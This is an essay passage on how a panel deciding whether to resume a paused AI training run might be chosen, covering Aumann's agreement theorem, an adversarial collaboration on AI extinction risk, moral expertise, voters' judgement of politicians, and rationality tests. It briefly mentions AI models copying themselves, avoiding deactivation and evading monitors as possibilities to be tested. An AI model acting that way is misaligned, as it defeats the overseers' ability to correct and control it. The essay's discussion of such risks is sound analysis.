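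Another of Aumann's examples, adapted here to the paused run, shows that agreement can take more than one exchange. The system is in one of four conditions, which Ruth and Omar consider equally likely, and it is dangerous in conditions 1 and 4. Ruth's test shows only whether the system is in one of conditions 1 and 2 or one of conditions 3 and 4. Omar's test shows only whether it is in condition 4. Each knows what the other's test can show. The system is actually in condition 1.

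1. Ruth knows that the condition is 1 or 2, so she puts the chance of danger at 1/2. Omar knows only that it isn't 4, so he puts the chance at 1/3.
2. Omar announces 1/3. In condition 4 he would have announced certainty, so both now know that both have ruled out condition 4. Ruth had already done so and stays at 1/2.
3. Ruth announces 1/2. In condition 3 she would by now have known that the system was safe and announced 0. Omar therefore rules out condition 3 and moves to 1/2.

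Omar learned something when Ruth repeated her estimate, even though she never changed it. They agreed on an estimate of 1/2 for a system that is certainly dangerous, because the theorem guarantees that they will agree but not that their estimate will be accurate.

To prove this, let P be the set of possibilities that their common knowledge leaves open. If Ruth's estimate *q* is common knowledge, she would give *q* whatever evidence she might have seen within P. The probability of danger across all of P must therefore also be *q*. By the same argument, if Omar's estimate *r* is common knowledge, the probability across P is *r*. With a shared prior there is only one such probability, so *q* = *r*.

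In a paper summarised by the economics site Econlib, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson used such results to argue that people cannot honestly disagree if they know each other's opinions and would believe the same things given the same information. Their reason was that a person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. If they are right, two panel members who still disagree after fully exchanging views can't both be honest and rational.

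But that conclusion depends on the shared prior. Suppose that, before any testing, Ruth gives the system a 10% chance of being dangerous and Omar gives it 0.1%. A test produces a result that is twice as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, Ruth's estimate rises to about 18% and Omar's to about 0.2%. Neither has made a mistake, and they have no more evidence to exchange, but Ruth's estimate is still about ninety times Omar's.

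Scholars disagree about whether rational people could start from different priors. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann thought that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily". He didn't consider that conclusive, because such people might suspect each other of systematic bias. On a real panel, that suspicion would be enough to keep the members from agreeing.

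*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, which examines what happens when any one member of a group can act alone, also doubts that the theorem applies to practical disputes. It calls the assumption of identical priors problematic and notes that people may struggle to make their honest estimates common knowledge. For example, a panel member who owns shares in the company has a reason to announce a lower estimate than her real one, and colleagues who know about the shares have a reason to discount her estimate even if it is honest.

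Even if every condition held, the theorem would guarantee only that the members assign the same probabilities. Omar and Ruth already do, and they vote in opposite ways. The 2011 claim therefore depends on what "shared premises" covers. If it covers both priors and values, the claim is close to true, but it then assumes agreement on most of what a panel would argue about.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

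The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to bring able people's views closer together. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. This one ran in April and May 2023 and concerned how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover.

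The institute recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and members of the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, had recommended them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They debated online, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for events that might change their minds.

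Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After two months, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. The debate explained little of even the small movement that occurred. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

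Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates, and turned the most promising into forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that narrowing would come if the testers found no such abilities, because the concerned participants would then become a little less worried.

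The two sides agreed more than one would expect from their headline figures. Both thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned a 40% chance, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. But the concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, while the sceptics expected this by about 2450.

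Much of the remaining disagreement concerned how to think about an event with no precedent. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and that many separate things would have to go wrong for everyone to die. The concerned pointed to the many species that died out after humans arrived, and thought people would survive only if many separate things went right. Rosenberg and colleagues say that the groups began with different priors and then received little new evidence. The groups also distrusted each other's judgement. If several leading AI alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned participants would become much less worried, but the median sceptic's view would not change. Aumann's theorem does not predict how people in this position will behave.

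The experiment shows that disagreement can survive long, careful and mostly friendly argument, but not how common such disagreement is among good reasoners, because the institute picked these people for their disagreement. A defender of the 2011 claim could answer that the participants weren't rational enough, and nobody can prove otherwise. But a panel also has to be chosen from real people, and there is little reason to expect its members to agree unanimously when these 22 did not come close.

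Scholars in other fields who have tried the method report better results, though rarely a complete change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% said that it was complicated. Those scholars could usually test their disagreement by running a study together, but no equivalent experiment exists for disagreements about the end of the century.

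Disputes about AI risk seem to be largely about facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on a popular podcast, and found that the two sides differed mainly over causes and predictions, not morality. This gives some support to screening for rationality, since good judgement ought to help with predictions. However, a panel deciding on a training run also has to say how much danger it would accept, which people debating how dangerous AI is don't have to do.

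Large factual disagreements can also matter less than they appear to. One sceptic in the collaboration said that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. The panel should therefore ask members what they would do as well as what they believe, because they may agree on a decision even if they never agree on a probability.

### Could experts in ethics settle the rest?

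A panel divided over values could consult moral philosophers, who have spent years on questions about risk, consent and future generations that most panel members will first face in the week of the vote. A philosopher could ask Omar, for example, whether he would accept the same 1% risk again for the next run, and the one after that. Ten runs with independent risks of 1% carry a 9.6% chance of at least one disaster. Omar might accept that too, but he might also realise that he had been thinking of the risk as something to take once. A philosopher could also notice when a member cites the benefits to future generations as a reason to hurry but leaves those generations out when counting the loss. People can reason well or badly about values, and training probably makes some difference.

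Defenders of moral expertise can also reply that disagreement among philosophers doesn't disprove their expertise, since AI researchers disagree at least as sharply and few people conclude that they have no special knowledge of AI. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero.

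The best argument against giving ethicists the decision is that, even if all this is true, no one could tell which ethicist was right. We can check a forecaster who says "1%" on a thousand occasions by counting how often the event happened, but no count can show whether a disaster is 50 or 500 times as bad as success is good. Equally careful philosophers will give different answers because they start from different theories, so whoever appoints the ethicist would largely be choosing the answer. On one theory, extinction deprives the world of everyone who would otherwise have lived, so almost no benefit could justify a noticeable risk of it. On another, only harm to people who exist now or will exist anyway counts, so the loss, though terrible, is far smaller.

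The comparison with AI researchers is also weakened because ethicists' judgments can't be tested against events in a comparable way. Outsiders will eventually see which researchers were wrong about at least some of their predictions, and can then adjust their trust. Estlund's worry about hidden shared biases applies to ethicists too, although Steingrüber and Baum warn that critics would have to show how large the risk is.

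The case against seems stronger on who should decide, and the case for on whom to consult. Steingrüber and Baum divide a judgement about what ought to be done into finding the relevant reasons, weighing them, and combining them into a verdict. Ethicists can help the panel a lot by finding reasons it has missed and checking that its verdict follows from its stated weights. But the weights are better left to someone with a right to choose for the people at risk. On the arguments of the previous section, that usually means an elected government or a body that answers to one.

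A government could separate questions of fact from questions of value by setting a limit on risk in advance. It might, for instance, forbid any training run with more than a one in a thousand chance of killing a million people, and leave the panel to judge whether a run met that standard. But a fixed limit ignores how much good a particular run might do, and a panel that disliked the limit could adjust its estimates to get the answer it wanted. Publishing the estimates would make such adjustments easier to spot, at least where the estimates could later be checked against events.

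### Where a competence screen can help

A screen is most useful for factual questions that will be answered soon, such as whether the model will evade its monitors during the next round of tests or whether a rival will reach the same level within six months. Forecasting tournaments have produced evidence about who answers short-range questions well, and a founder could use it to choose members. A screen could also test for consistency. Rosenberg and colleagues had to drop thirteen logically incoherent forecasts, about 2% of the total, and a candidate who often makes such mistakes will struggle with a decision like the one facing Omar and Ruth.

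It is much less clear that a screen can find people who are good at estimating the chance of catastrophe over several decades. Rosenberg and colleagues say that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well that far ahead, and that most forecasting research covers political events within two years. Good short-range forecasters may also be good long-range ones, but the collaboration gives a reason for caution, since answers to near-term questions explained so little of the gap.

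The choice of screen could even decide the estimate. A test based on forecasting records would have admitted most of the sceptics, though several of the concerned had strong records too. A test of knowledge about AI safety would have favoured the concerned. Each side can explain why the other's test is misleading. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* finds that the AI experts least familiar with safety research are also the least worried, which suggests that ignorance makes people complacent. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests the opposite bias, because people who are already pessimistic about catastrophes may be more likely to become experts in them, and their work doesn't necessarily correct their pessimism. Both explanations are plausible and could be true at once.

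Founders who can't tell which group is right should probably admit people by both routes and record the two sets of estimates separately, since an average would hide the disagreement. They can then check whether the disagreement affects the decision. Suppose the collaboration's final medians, 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group, applied to a single training run. If success is worth 1, the concerned group would refuse to resume if disaster counted as a loss of more than 4, and the sceptics would refuse above about 830. At Ruth's figure of 500, the groups would vote differently and the panel would have to decide whose forecast to trust, but at 1,000 both would vote to keep the run stopped.

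## What elections select for

A screen for rationality is worth building only if elections work badly without one. The 2011 LessWrong author was sure that they do, arguing that votes go to the best persuaders. This complaint is about 2,400 years old, and economists and psychologists have since proposed a mechanism for it and tested parts of it.

### The orator and the doctor

In Plato's *Gorgias*, a teacher of rhetoric boasts that he has often talked patients into accepting medicine or surgery when their doctor could not. He says that an orator would beat a doctor if the two competed before an assembly for a post as doctor. Socrates replies that this works only on an audience that knows no medicine. He also imagines a doctor and a pastry cook competing before children over which understands food, and says that the doctor would starve.

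Plato's *Republic* applies the idea to government through a story about a ship. The ship's owner is big and strong but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of navigation. The sailors, who have never learned to steer, beg him for the helm. They praise whoever is best at persuading or overpowering him, and they call the one person who has studied the stars and winds a useless stargazer. Most readers think the owner represents the people and the sailors represent the politicians.

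The boast in the *Gorgias* can also be used to defend elections. The doctor's knowledge was no use to the patients until someone persuaded them to accept the treatment they needed. Someone who decides on safeguards for AI also has to persuade companies, ministers and foreign governments to accept them. Elections would be at fault only if they rewarded persuasion at the expense of judgement.

The modern version of the charge relies on incentives and doesn't assume that voters are foolish. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that it is rational for most voters to stay poorly informed. Suppose a voter has one chance in 100,000 of deciding the result, and the better candidate would be worth £5,000 to her. Finding out which candidate is better is worth about 5p to her, too little to justify an evening's reading. She will go by what she comes across without effort, such as a face on a poster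 or half a minute of a speech. A candidate's judgement shows only over many decisions, and even then an outsider may mistake luck for skill. Candidates know this, so they put their effort into speech and appearance.

The calculation changes if the voter cares about other people. If the better candidate would be worth £5,000 to each of 100,000 neighbours, and the voter cares about each of them as much as herself, then finding out which candidate is better is worth £5,000 to her. Few people are that generous, but many seem to vote with others in mind, so we can't determine from incentives how carefully they compare candidates.

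### Judging by faces

Psychologists have tested the charge that elections reward appearance. In *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes*, Todorov, Mandisodza and colleagues (2005) asked people to judge the competence of candidates for the US Congress from their faces alone. The candidate who looked more competent had won 68.8% of the 2004 Senate races, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Seeing the faces for one second was enough to predict winners, and the bigger the difference in apparent competence, the bigger the winner's margin tended to be. The result for the House of Representatives is more reliable, because only about a third of the Senate's 100 seats come up at any one election. The more competent-looking candidate won 66.8% of 600 House races in 2002 and 2004, according to Princeton University's *Candidates' 'face value' could influence voter behavior*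 (2005).

The participants also rated the faces for attractiveness, honesty, charisma and likeability, among other traits, and none of those ratings predicted the results. This doesn't quite fit the charge that voters prefer charm. If the faces did influence voters, they were looking for competence but judging it by appearance, which is a poor guide.

Antonakis and Dalgas, in *Predicting Elections*, used photographs of the winner and runner-up in 57 run-offs from the 2002 French parliamentary election. They showed one pair to each of 684 Swiss students, who rated which candidate looked more competent, more intelligent and the better leader. None of the students recognised either face. In a separate experiment, 681 children aged 5 to 13 played a computer game about sailing from Troy to Ithaca, then chose one of two candidates' faces as captain for a repeat of the voyage. The children picked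 the election winners about as well as the adults did, and their accuracy did not depend on age.

Antonakis and Dalgas stress figures of 72% for the students and 71% for the children, but these are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the pairs, among other things. The participants' actual choices were right 60% of the time in the first experiment and 64% in the second, so they did clearly better than guessing but were still wrong in more than a third of cases.

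The choice of races also limits the result. Antonakis and Dalgas used only races in which the sitting member lost, reasoning that this made the test harder because someone who had won before was unlikely to look incompetent. But France had swung from left to right between the two elections, so most of the losers were probably on the left. If candidates on the right dressed or posed in a way that looked more competent, the participants would have picked winners even if voters had ignored faces.

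Later work supports the general finding but does not show that it is universal. According to *Effects of masculinity vs. femininity on competence judgement of politician faces*, competence is the trait that has most consistently predicted election results. Lin, Adolphs and Alvarez (2017), in *Cultural effects on the association between election outcomes and face-based trait inferences*, note that most of the research concerns European countries and white candidates. They knew of only four studies that had directly compared white and Asian cultures, and those had methodological problems and conflicting results. *The Political Gender Gap* reports that apparent competence significantly predicted the vote for 60 men who ran for the House in 2006, but not for 46 women. Even this is doubtful as a replication, because the coefficient for the men is negative, which would mean that competent-looking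 candidates did worse unless the scale was reversed.

These are all correlations, so the candidates' faces may not have caused the results. Parties might run their more impressive-looking candidates in seats they expect to win, or well-funded candidates might buy better photographs.

Antonakis and Dalgas cite evidence that people cannot tell an adult's intelligence from their face. If faces do sway voters, the effect would therefore be a little like tossing a coin between the candidates. It would weaken any tendency to elect the abler candidate but would not systematically favour the less able one, so the winners would still be at least as able, on average, as the people on the ballot. Their ability then depends a good deal on who gets on to the ballot.

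### Tests that politicians took as teenagers

To measure how able election winners are, researchers need a test that politicians took long before anyone knew they would enter politics. Sweden and Finland have one because their armed forces tested most young men for conscription.

Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, linked the records of more than 200,000 Swedish candidates to population registers and, for men born between 1951 and 1980, to their conscription tests. The written test covered problem-solving and numerical, verbal, spatial and technical ability. Members of parliament had scored on average 0.84 standard deviations above the mean for the male population, a score higher than that of about 80% of Swedish men. Mayors had averaged 0.68 standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 75%.

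Candidates who failed to win a council seat scored closest to the population average, councillors scored higher, mayors higher still, and MPs highest. Army psychologists had also interviewed conscripts with average or higher cognitive scores to judge their leadership potential, and mayors scored 0.70 SD above the population average on that measure.

Family background can explain only a modest part of politicians' high cognitive scores. Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their own brothers and found a gap in scores 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population. The incomes of councillors' fathers were spread almost evenly across the Swedish range, and those of MPs' and mayors' fathers were fairly close to an even spread. The fathers of doctors and of chief executives of large companies were much richer. In Sweden, at least, voters got able politicians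 without a hereditary elite, although women and people born abroad were under-represented.

Founders who cared only about test scores could still choose a group that scores higher than a parliament. Swedish mayors scored the same as chief executives of companies with 25 to 250 employees, but doctors, lawyers and academic social scientists had higher cognitive scores. However, academic economists and political scientists had some of the lowest leadership scores of any group compared.

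The Swedish evidence has two gaps. Only men took the conscription tests, although a measure of earning power that covers both sexes suggests that parties and voters were at least as selective about women as about men. The conscripts were 18 or 19, so their scores cannot show how well they would weigh a difficult decision at 50.

A third limit, which matters more for the charge against voters, is that Swedish parties rank their own candidates and seats go mostly to the names at the top. Voters have been able to mark a preference for one candidate since 1998, but only a handful of people have been elected this way ahead of candidates their party ranked higher. Of the MPs elected in 2010, 72% had previously won a council seat for the same party, so party colleagues had often had years to watch them at work. Selection in Sweden is therefore partly co-optation, and the country's result may reflect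 the judgement of party insiders more than that of voters.

### Finland, where voters pick the person

Finnish voters have much more control. Each voter writes down one candidate's number, and each party's seats go to its candidates with the most personal votes. Parties usually list their candidates alphabetically, so the order doesn't show whom they prefer. A voter in a typical municipality chooses from 76 candidates. If good talkers could easily sway voters, the effect should show up in this system.

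Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues, in *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (2025), compared conscription scores for candidates, winners and other men. The army's test has three parts, each with 40 questions. These are the average scores:

| Group (men only) | Verbal | Arithmetic | Visuospatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 22.5 | 20.1 | 25.4 |
| Council candidates who lost | 24.0 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
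| Elected councillors | 25.0 | 22.7 | 26.1 |
| Parliamentary candidates who lost | 26.1 | 23.3 | 27.4 |
| Members of parliament | 27.8 | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Men with a graduate degree | 29.0 | 27.3 | 28.8 |

MPs scored about three-quarters of an SD above the population on the verbal part, two-thirds on arithmetic, and a quarter on the visuospatial part, which asks people to complete patterns. Councillors scored roughly a third of an SD above the population on the first two and a tenth on the last. On a general intelligence score combining the three parts, Jokela and colleagues found selection very similar to Sweden's, despite the different voting system.

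MPs stand out most on the verbal part, but arithmetic predicted winning better than verbal skill when Jokela and colleagues compared municipal candidates who were alike on the other traits they measured. An extra SD in arithmetic went with a rise of 4.4 percentage points in the chance of winning a seat, against 1.3 points for an extra SD in verbal skill. The figures were 3.0 and 1.8 after they adjusted for education, income, party and municipality. Candidates don't campaign on their skill at completing number series, so voters seem to have picked up some sign of general ability, perhaps from a candidate's job or reputation. They didn't reward every kind of ability, though, since candidates with higher visuospatial scores were slightly less likely to win when the other traits were equal.

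The personality test bears on the 2011 author's suspicion that voters choose people who will exploit them. One scale measures dutifulness, for instance whether someone would return excess change to a shop. Elected councillors scored about 0.4 SD above the population on it, and losing candidates about 0.25 SD above. A manipulative teenager could give honest-sounding answers, but the test also includes a scale for catching people who try to look good, and politicians scored less than a tenth of an SD above other men on it. This is decent evidence that Finnish elections do not favour dishonest candidates, though it relies on what people said about themselves at 18.

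One reason for caution is that Finnish voters are unusually likely to know their local candidates. In a survey on the 2017 municipal election, about half said they knew their candidate personally, and fewer than 10% had learned about the candidate through the campaign. The median candidate spent less than €200. Voters in a small town have seen their neighbours run a school board or a football club, and can choose on that basis. But selection was stronger in larger municipalities, and stronger still for parliament, so acquaintance can't be the whole explanation.

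Jokela and colleagues found that winners were more able, on average, than losers on the same ballots. They could not separate the effect of voters' choices from the effects of parties' selection of candidates and people's own decisions to stand. They suspect that the decision to stand matters a great deal in local elections, because Finnish parties accept most people who are willing.

It is less certain that abler politicians govern better. Jokela and colleagues studied municipal finances after close contests within parties, where chance largely decided who got the seat. Councils that happened to gain members with a stronger wish to lead had healthier finances afterwards. The same may be true of councils that gained members with higher cognitive scores, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell.

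### Politicians' mistakes

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, compared how politicians and citizens reason. They gave the same short policy problems to several hundred sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, in interviews, and to thousands of citizens online. They concluded that the politicians were as prone as other people to common decision-making errors, and sometimes more prone. The figures in *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"* support the first part of that conclusion better than the second.

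The clearest error came from a problem in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. In its standard form, some participants choose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Others choose between 400 people certainly dying and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. The options are the same, so the wording should make no difference. Among politicians, 41% took the gamble when the wording was about lives saved and 80% when it was about deaths. Among citizens, the figures were 36% and 71%. A lobbyist could therefore change legislators' decision on AI by describing the same risk differently.

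Politicians also leaned towards whichever policy they were told was already in place. They chose between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and the other with 5% growth and a 5% deficit, and the researchers varied which plan was described as the existing policy. The first plan was chosen by 69% of politicians when it was described as the existing policy and by 34% when the second plan was. Overall, 67% of politicians and 64% of citizens stayed with the existing plan, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

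The claim that politicians do worse than citizens rests mainly on a problem about sunk costs, which are money that can't be recovered. In the problem, a government has put $500 million into a loan scheme for small businesses, and the scheme has returned $50 million or $200 million less than planned. Officials ask for another $100 million, which 84% of the politicians and 71% of the citizens agreed to pay. In Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018), Sheffer and Loewen suggest that the same tendency keeps governments in failing wars and obsolete building projects.

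But agreeing wasn't obviously a mistake. The officials in the problem predict that spending another $100 million will recover that money and the earlier loss, for a total of $150 million or $300 million depending on the size of the loss. Paying makes sense for anyone who believes them, but not for anyone who doubts them because the first forecast was so wrong. If the politicians were spending more because of the money already lost, more of them would presumably have agreed after the larger loss. Yet 86% agreed after the small loss and 81% after the large one, and the difference was not significant. The politicians may instead have trusted officials more than the citizens did. That is a different habit, but it would also be worrying in someone who has to judge an AI company's safety forecasts.

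The politicians did better on one measure, consistency. Sheffer and colleagues asked people to choose between $10 million for a community centre soon and a larger sum after two years, and repeated the question with different sums. About half of the citizens gave inconsistent answers, compared with about 30% of the politicians. The politicians had an interviewer in the room, which may have made them more careful. Politicians and citizens who answered consistently were almost equally patient.

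For some of the problems, half of the participants also read that an election was a month away and that reporters wanted to know their decision. This made no significant difference to the politicians' answers on the loan scheme or the economic plans. Landa and Pevnick's treatment model predicts that having to face the voters makes legislators decide more carefully. These results show no sign of that, although a sentence in a questionnaire is a weak substitute for a real election.

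### How clever people can make ordinary mistakes

The Nordic results and those of Sheffer and colleagues do not contradict each other. They come from different countries, so the Belgian, Canadian and Israeli politicians might have had unremarkable scores on a conscription test. Even if they would have scored as well as Swedish MPs, intelligence and rationality are different qualities. In an intelligence test, people are given a problem to solve. The difficulty in the disease problem is noticing that the wording is affecting the choice, and a clever person who doesn't notice this won't use his intelligence to correct for it.

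Higher intelligence might bring little extra resistance to such errors. If the correlation between the two were 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, a group 0.84 SD above average in intelligence would be only about 0.17 SD above average in resistance (0.84 × 0.2), assuming nothing else set it apart. Another trait of politicians, such as overconfidence or a liking for action, could easily cancel so small an advantage.

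The job may also change people. Conscripts took their tests before they had careers, whereas Sheffer and colleagues tested politicians in office. A minister who drops a failing programme gives her opponents a failure to criticise, but if she keeps it going, she may have left the post before the consequences appear. After some years, persisting might become a habit, even when she answers a questionnaire with nothing at stake. In that case, replacing elected politicians with people who had passed a test would help only if the new members were free of the same pressures.

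The 2011 author's view of elections is therefore wrong about the intelligence of men who win office in Sweden and Finland. They are distinctly more intelligent than average, though less so than members of the most selective professions. This may not hold everywhere, and Dal Bó and colleagues warn against extending their results to the rest of the world.

Whether elections select for good judgement is still an open question. Sitting politicians make some of the same errors as everyone else, which suggests that elections do not screen those errors out. But none of these studies tested how accurately politicians put probabilities on future events, the skill that a body on AI would need most. Nor did any of them compare elected politicians, appointed experts and people chosen by lot on the same decisions. Without that comparison, the politicians' mistakes are not a reason to prefer expert panels,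 because experts might make them too.

### When persuasion becomes cheap

Almost all of this evidence comes from a time when a candidate had to be persuasive in person or pay people who were, but that is changing. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

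Conversations could have a much smaller effect on elections than on donations. A person who gives to charity after a conversation has usually not heard from a rival charity the same evening, while a voter hears from several sides and often has a party she has supported for years.

If AI has a large effect on campaigning, it could make elections worse at selecting able candidates. Jokela and colleagues suggest that a good campaign may be a sign of an able candidate, because running one takes ability. A voter who knows nothing about policy can then choose the better campaigner and still do reasonably well. Once AI systems can write a candidate's speeches and talk to each voter separately, voters can infer much less about the candidate from a good campaign. The advantage would pass to candidates with more money, better access to the strongest systems, or fewer scruples about using them. Favoring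 less scrupulous candidates would select against dutifulness, a trait for which Finnish politicians now stand out.

If, on the other hand, every serious candidate had equally good AI systems, none would gain much over the others, and voters might fall back on party, record or personal acquaintance. Voters could use AI as well. Downs's argument depends on information being expensive to gather, and an assistant that summarised a candidate's past decisions in a minute would bring that cost down close to the 5p that the answer is worth. This would help only if voters could trust the assistant not to favour a candidate.

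The danger is greater when the election is for a new body to regulate AI, because the companies it would regulate also make the most persuasive systems and would have a strong interest in who sat on it. Appointing a panel instead would not remove that interest, and a company would then need to persuade only a dozen people rather than millions of voters.

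## How rationality can be defined and measured

Founders who want to screen candidates for an AI panel for rationality first have to decide which kind they are looking for, because psychologists use the word for two different things. The psychologist Keith Stanovich defines epistemic rationality as how well someone's beliefs match the world, and instrumental rationality as behaving so as to get what one most wants with the means available (Visser, 2016, *Interview with Keith Stanovich (2016)*). The two usually go together, since someone with false beliefs will tend to choose the wrong means to her goals. But instrumental rationality doesn't require good goals. A lobbyist who most wants a bonus and earns it by getting a dangerous AI model approved is instrumentally rational by this definition.

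*Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) defines epistemic rationality a little differently, as holding beliefs that one's evidence strongly supports. The two definitions give different results when the evidence is misleading. In the earlier example with four possible conditions, Ruth and Omar's final estimate fitted their evidence but didn't match the facts. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of bad judgement, and a useful test needs enough questions for luck to even out.

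Burgoyne and colleagues describe fluid intelligence as the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, whereas rationality also depends on whether people bother to use that ability. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. It actually costs 5 cents. Nearly every adult can do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer often means that someone didn't stop to check.

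### The Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking

Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak put many puzzles of this kind into one battery, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), and published it in their book *The Rationality Quotient* (2016). The full version has 20 scored subtests and takes up to three hours. A shorter version takes about two. Tillema, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric properties of the short-form CART*, give sample items, which appear here in condensed form:

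| Skill | Problem | Best answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | A deck has seven A cards and three B cards. Ten times, you shuffle it and guess the top card, winning $100 for each correct guess. | A every time | A about seven times, B about three |
| Testing a rule | Tickets have a destination on one side and a means of travel on the other. Four of them show Baltimore, Washington, train and plane. Which would you turn over to check that all Baltimore tickets are for planes? | Baltimore and train | Baltimore and plane |
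| Reflection | Each cut takes a minute. How long does it take to cut a plank into 25 pieces? | 24 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Logic | All flowers are carbitops, and so are all tulips. Does it follow that tulips are flowers? | No | Yes |
| Considering every case | A box of fresh strawberries is at the top of a stack and a frozen box is at the bottom. The box between them has no label. Is a fresh box touching a frozen one? | Yes | Impossible to know |

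In the card game, someone who always guesses A can expect seven correct guesses and $700. Someone who guesses A seven times and B three times can expect (7 × 0.7) + (3 × 0.3) = 5.8 correct guesses, or $580. In the strawberry problem, a fresh box touches a frozen one whether the middle box is fresh or frozen. A panel would need the same habit of working through each possibility, because members who don't know whether a rival company will release its model next month may find that the right decision is the same in both cases.

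Other subtests measure habits that a single puzzle cannot reveal. Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on The Rationality Quotient* (2017), a blogger's notes on the book, describes how several of them work. To measure overconfidence, testers subtract the percentage of answers a person got right from that person's average confidence, so someone who feels 80% sure and is right 65% of the time is overconfident by 15 points. To measure framing, they present the same choice in different words at different times and check whether the person's answer changes.

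Four subtests cover what Stanovich calls contaminated mindware, meaning beliefs that get in the way of clear thinking, such as superstitions and conspiracy theories. People rate how far they agree with a list of statements, which may need to be adapted for other countries. When Tillema and colleagues translated the short version into Dutch, they had to replace 11 of the 24 conspiracy items because they were specific to North America. For instance, they replaced a claim about hidden dangers in fluoridated water with one about hidden dangers in nuclear reactors. Founders of an international AI body would have to adapt the lists for every country that sent candidates.

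Each subtest has its own points scale (0 to 18 for probability and statistics, 0 to 6 for considering every case), and the total combines all 20. Four questionnaires about thinking style, including one on open-mindedness, don't count towards it. Stanovich told Visser that the total had a reliability of 0.86, on a scale where 1 would mean no random error. The median for the subtests was 0.73, and four fell below 0.60. The total is therefore fairly reliable, but a low score on one subtest isn't a good enough reason for a founder to reject someone.

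Tillema and colleagues gave the short version to 185 first-year engineering students and found a further problem with the subtests. They tested whether the questions in each subtest measured a single quality, so that a higher score meant more of it. Only two of the twelve subtests did, those on probability arithmetic and conspiracy beliefs. In seven, the researchers found no set of questions that worked together well enough to rank the students. However, the students had no reason to try hard and left about a fifth of the answers blank on average, so candidates for a real post might produce clearer results.

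Stanovich replies to such complaints that rationality is not a single trait. He compares it to driving, where braking and cornering are both part of driving skill if both affect accidents, even if the people who are good at one aren't the people who are good at the other. This is a fair defence of adding up different skills, but safety researchers can count accidents to check which skills matter. The CART would need similar evidence that people with high totals go on to make better decisions, and Stanovich told Visser that predicting more than intelligence tests do was not one of his aims.

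### Is it an intelligence test under another name?

In a review of the book, Ritchie (2017) pointed to its finding that total CART scores had a correlation of 0.695 with scores on a short test of analogies, antonyms and vocabulary. Squaring the correlation shows that the short test accounted for 48% of the variation in CART scores. Ritchie thought the link would be even stronger with a fuller intelligence test and statistics that removed measurement error. He also argued that anyone who proposes a new test because existing tests miss something has to show that the new one predicts something the others don't.

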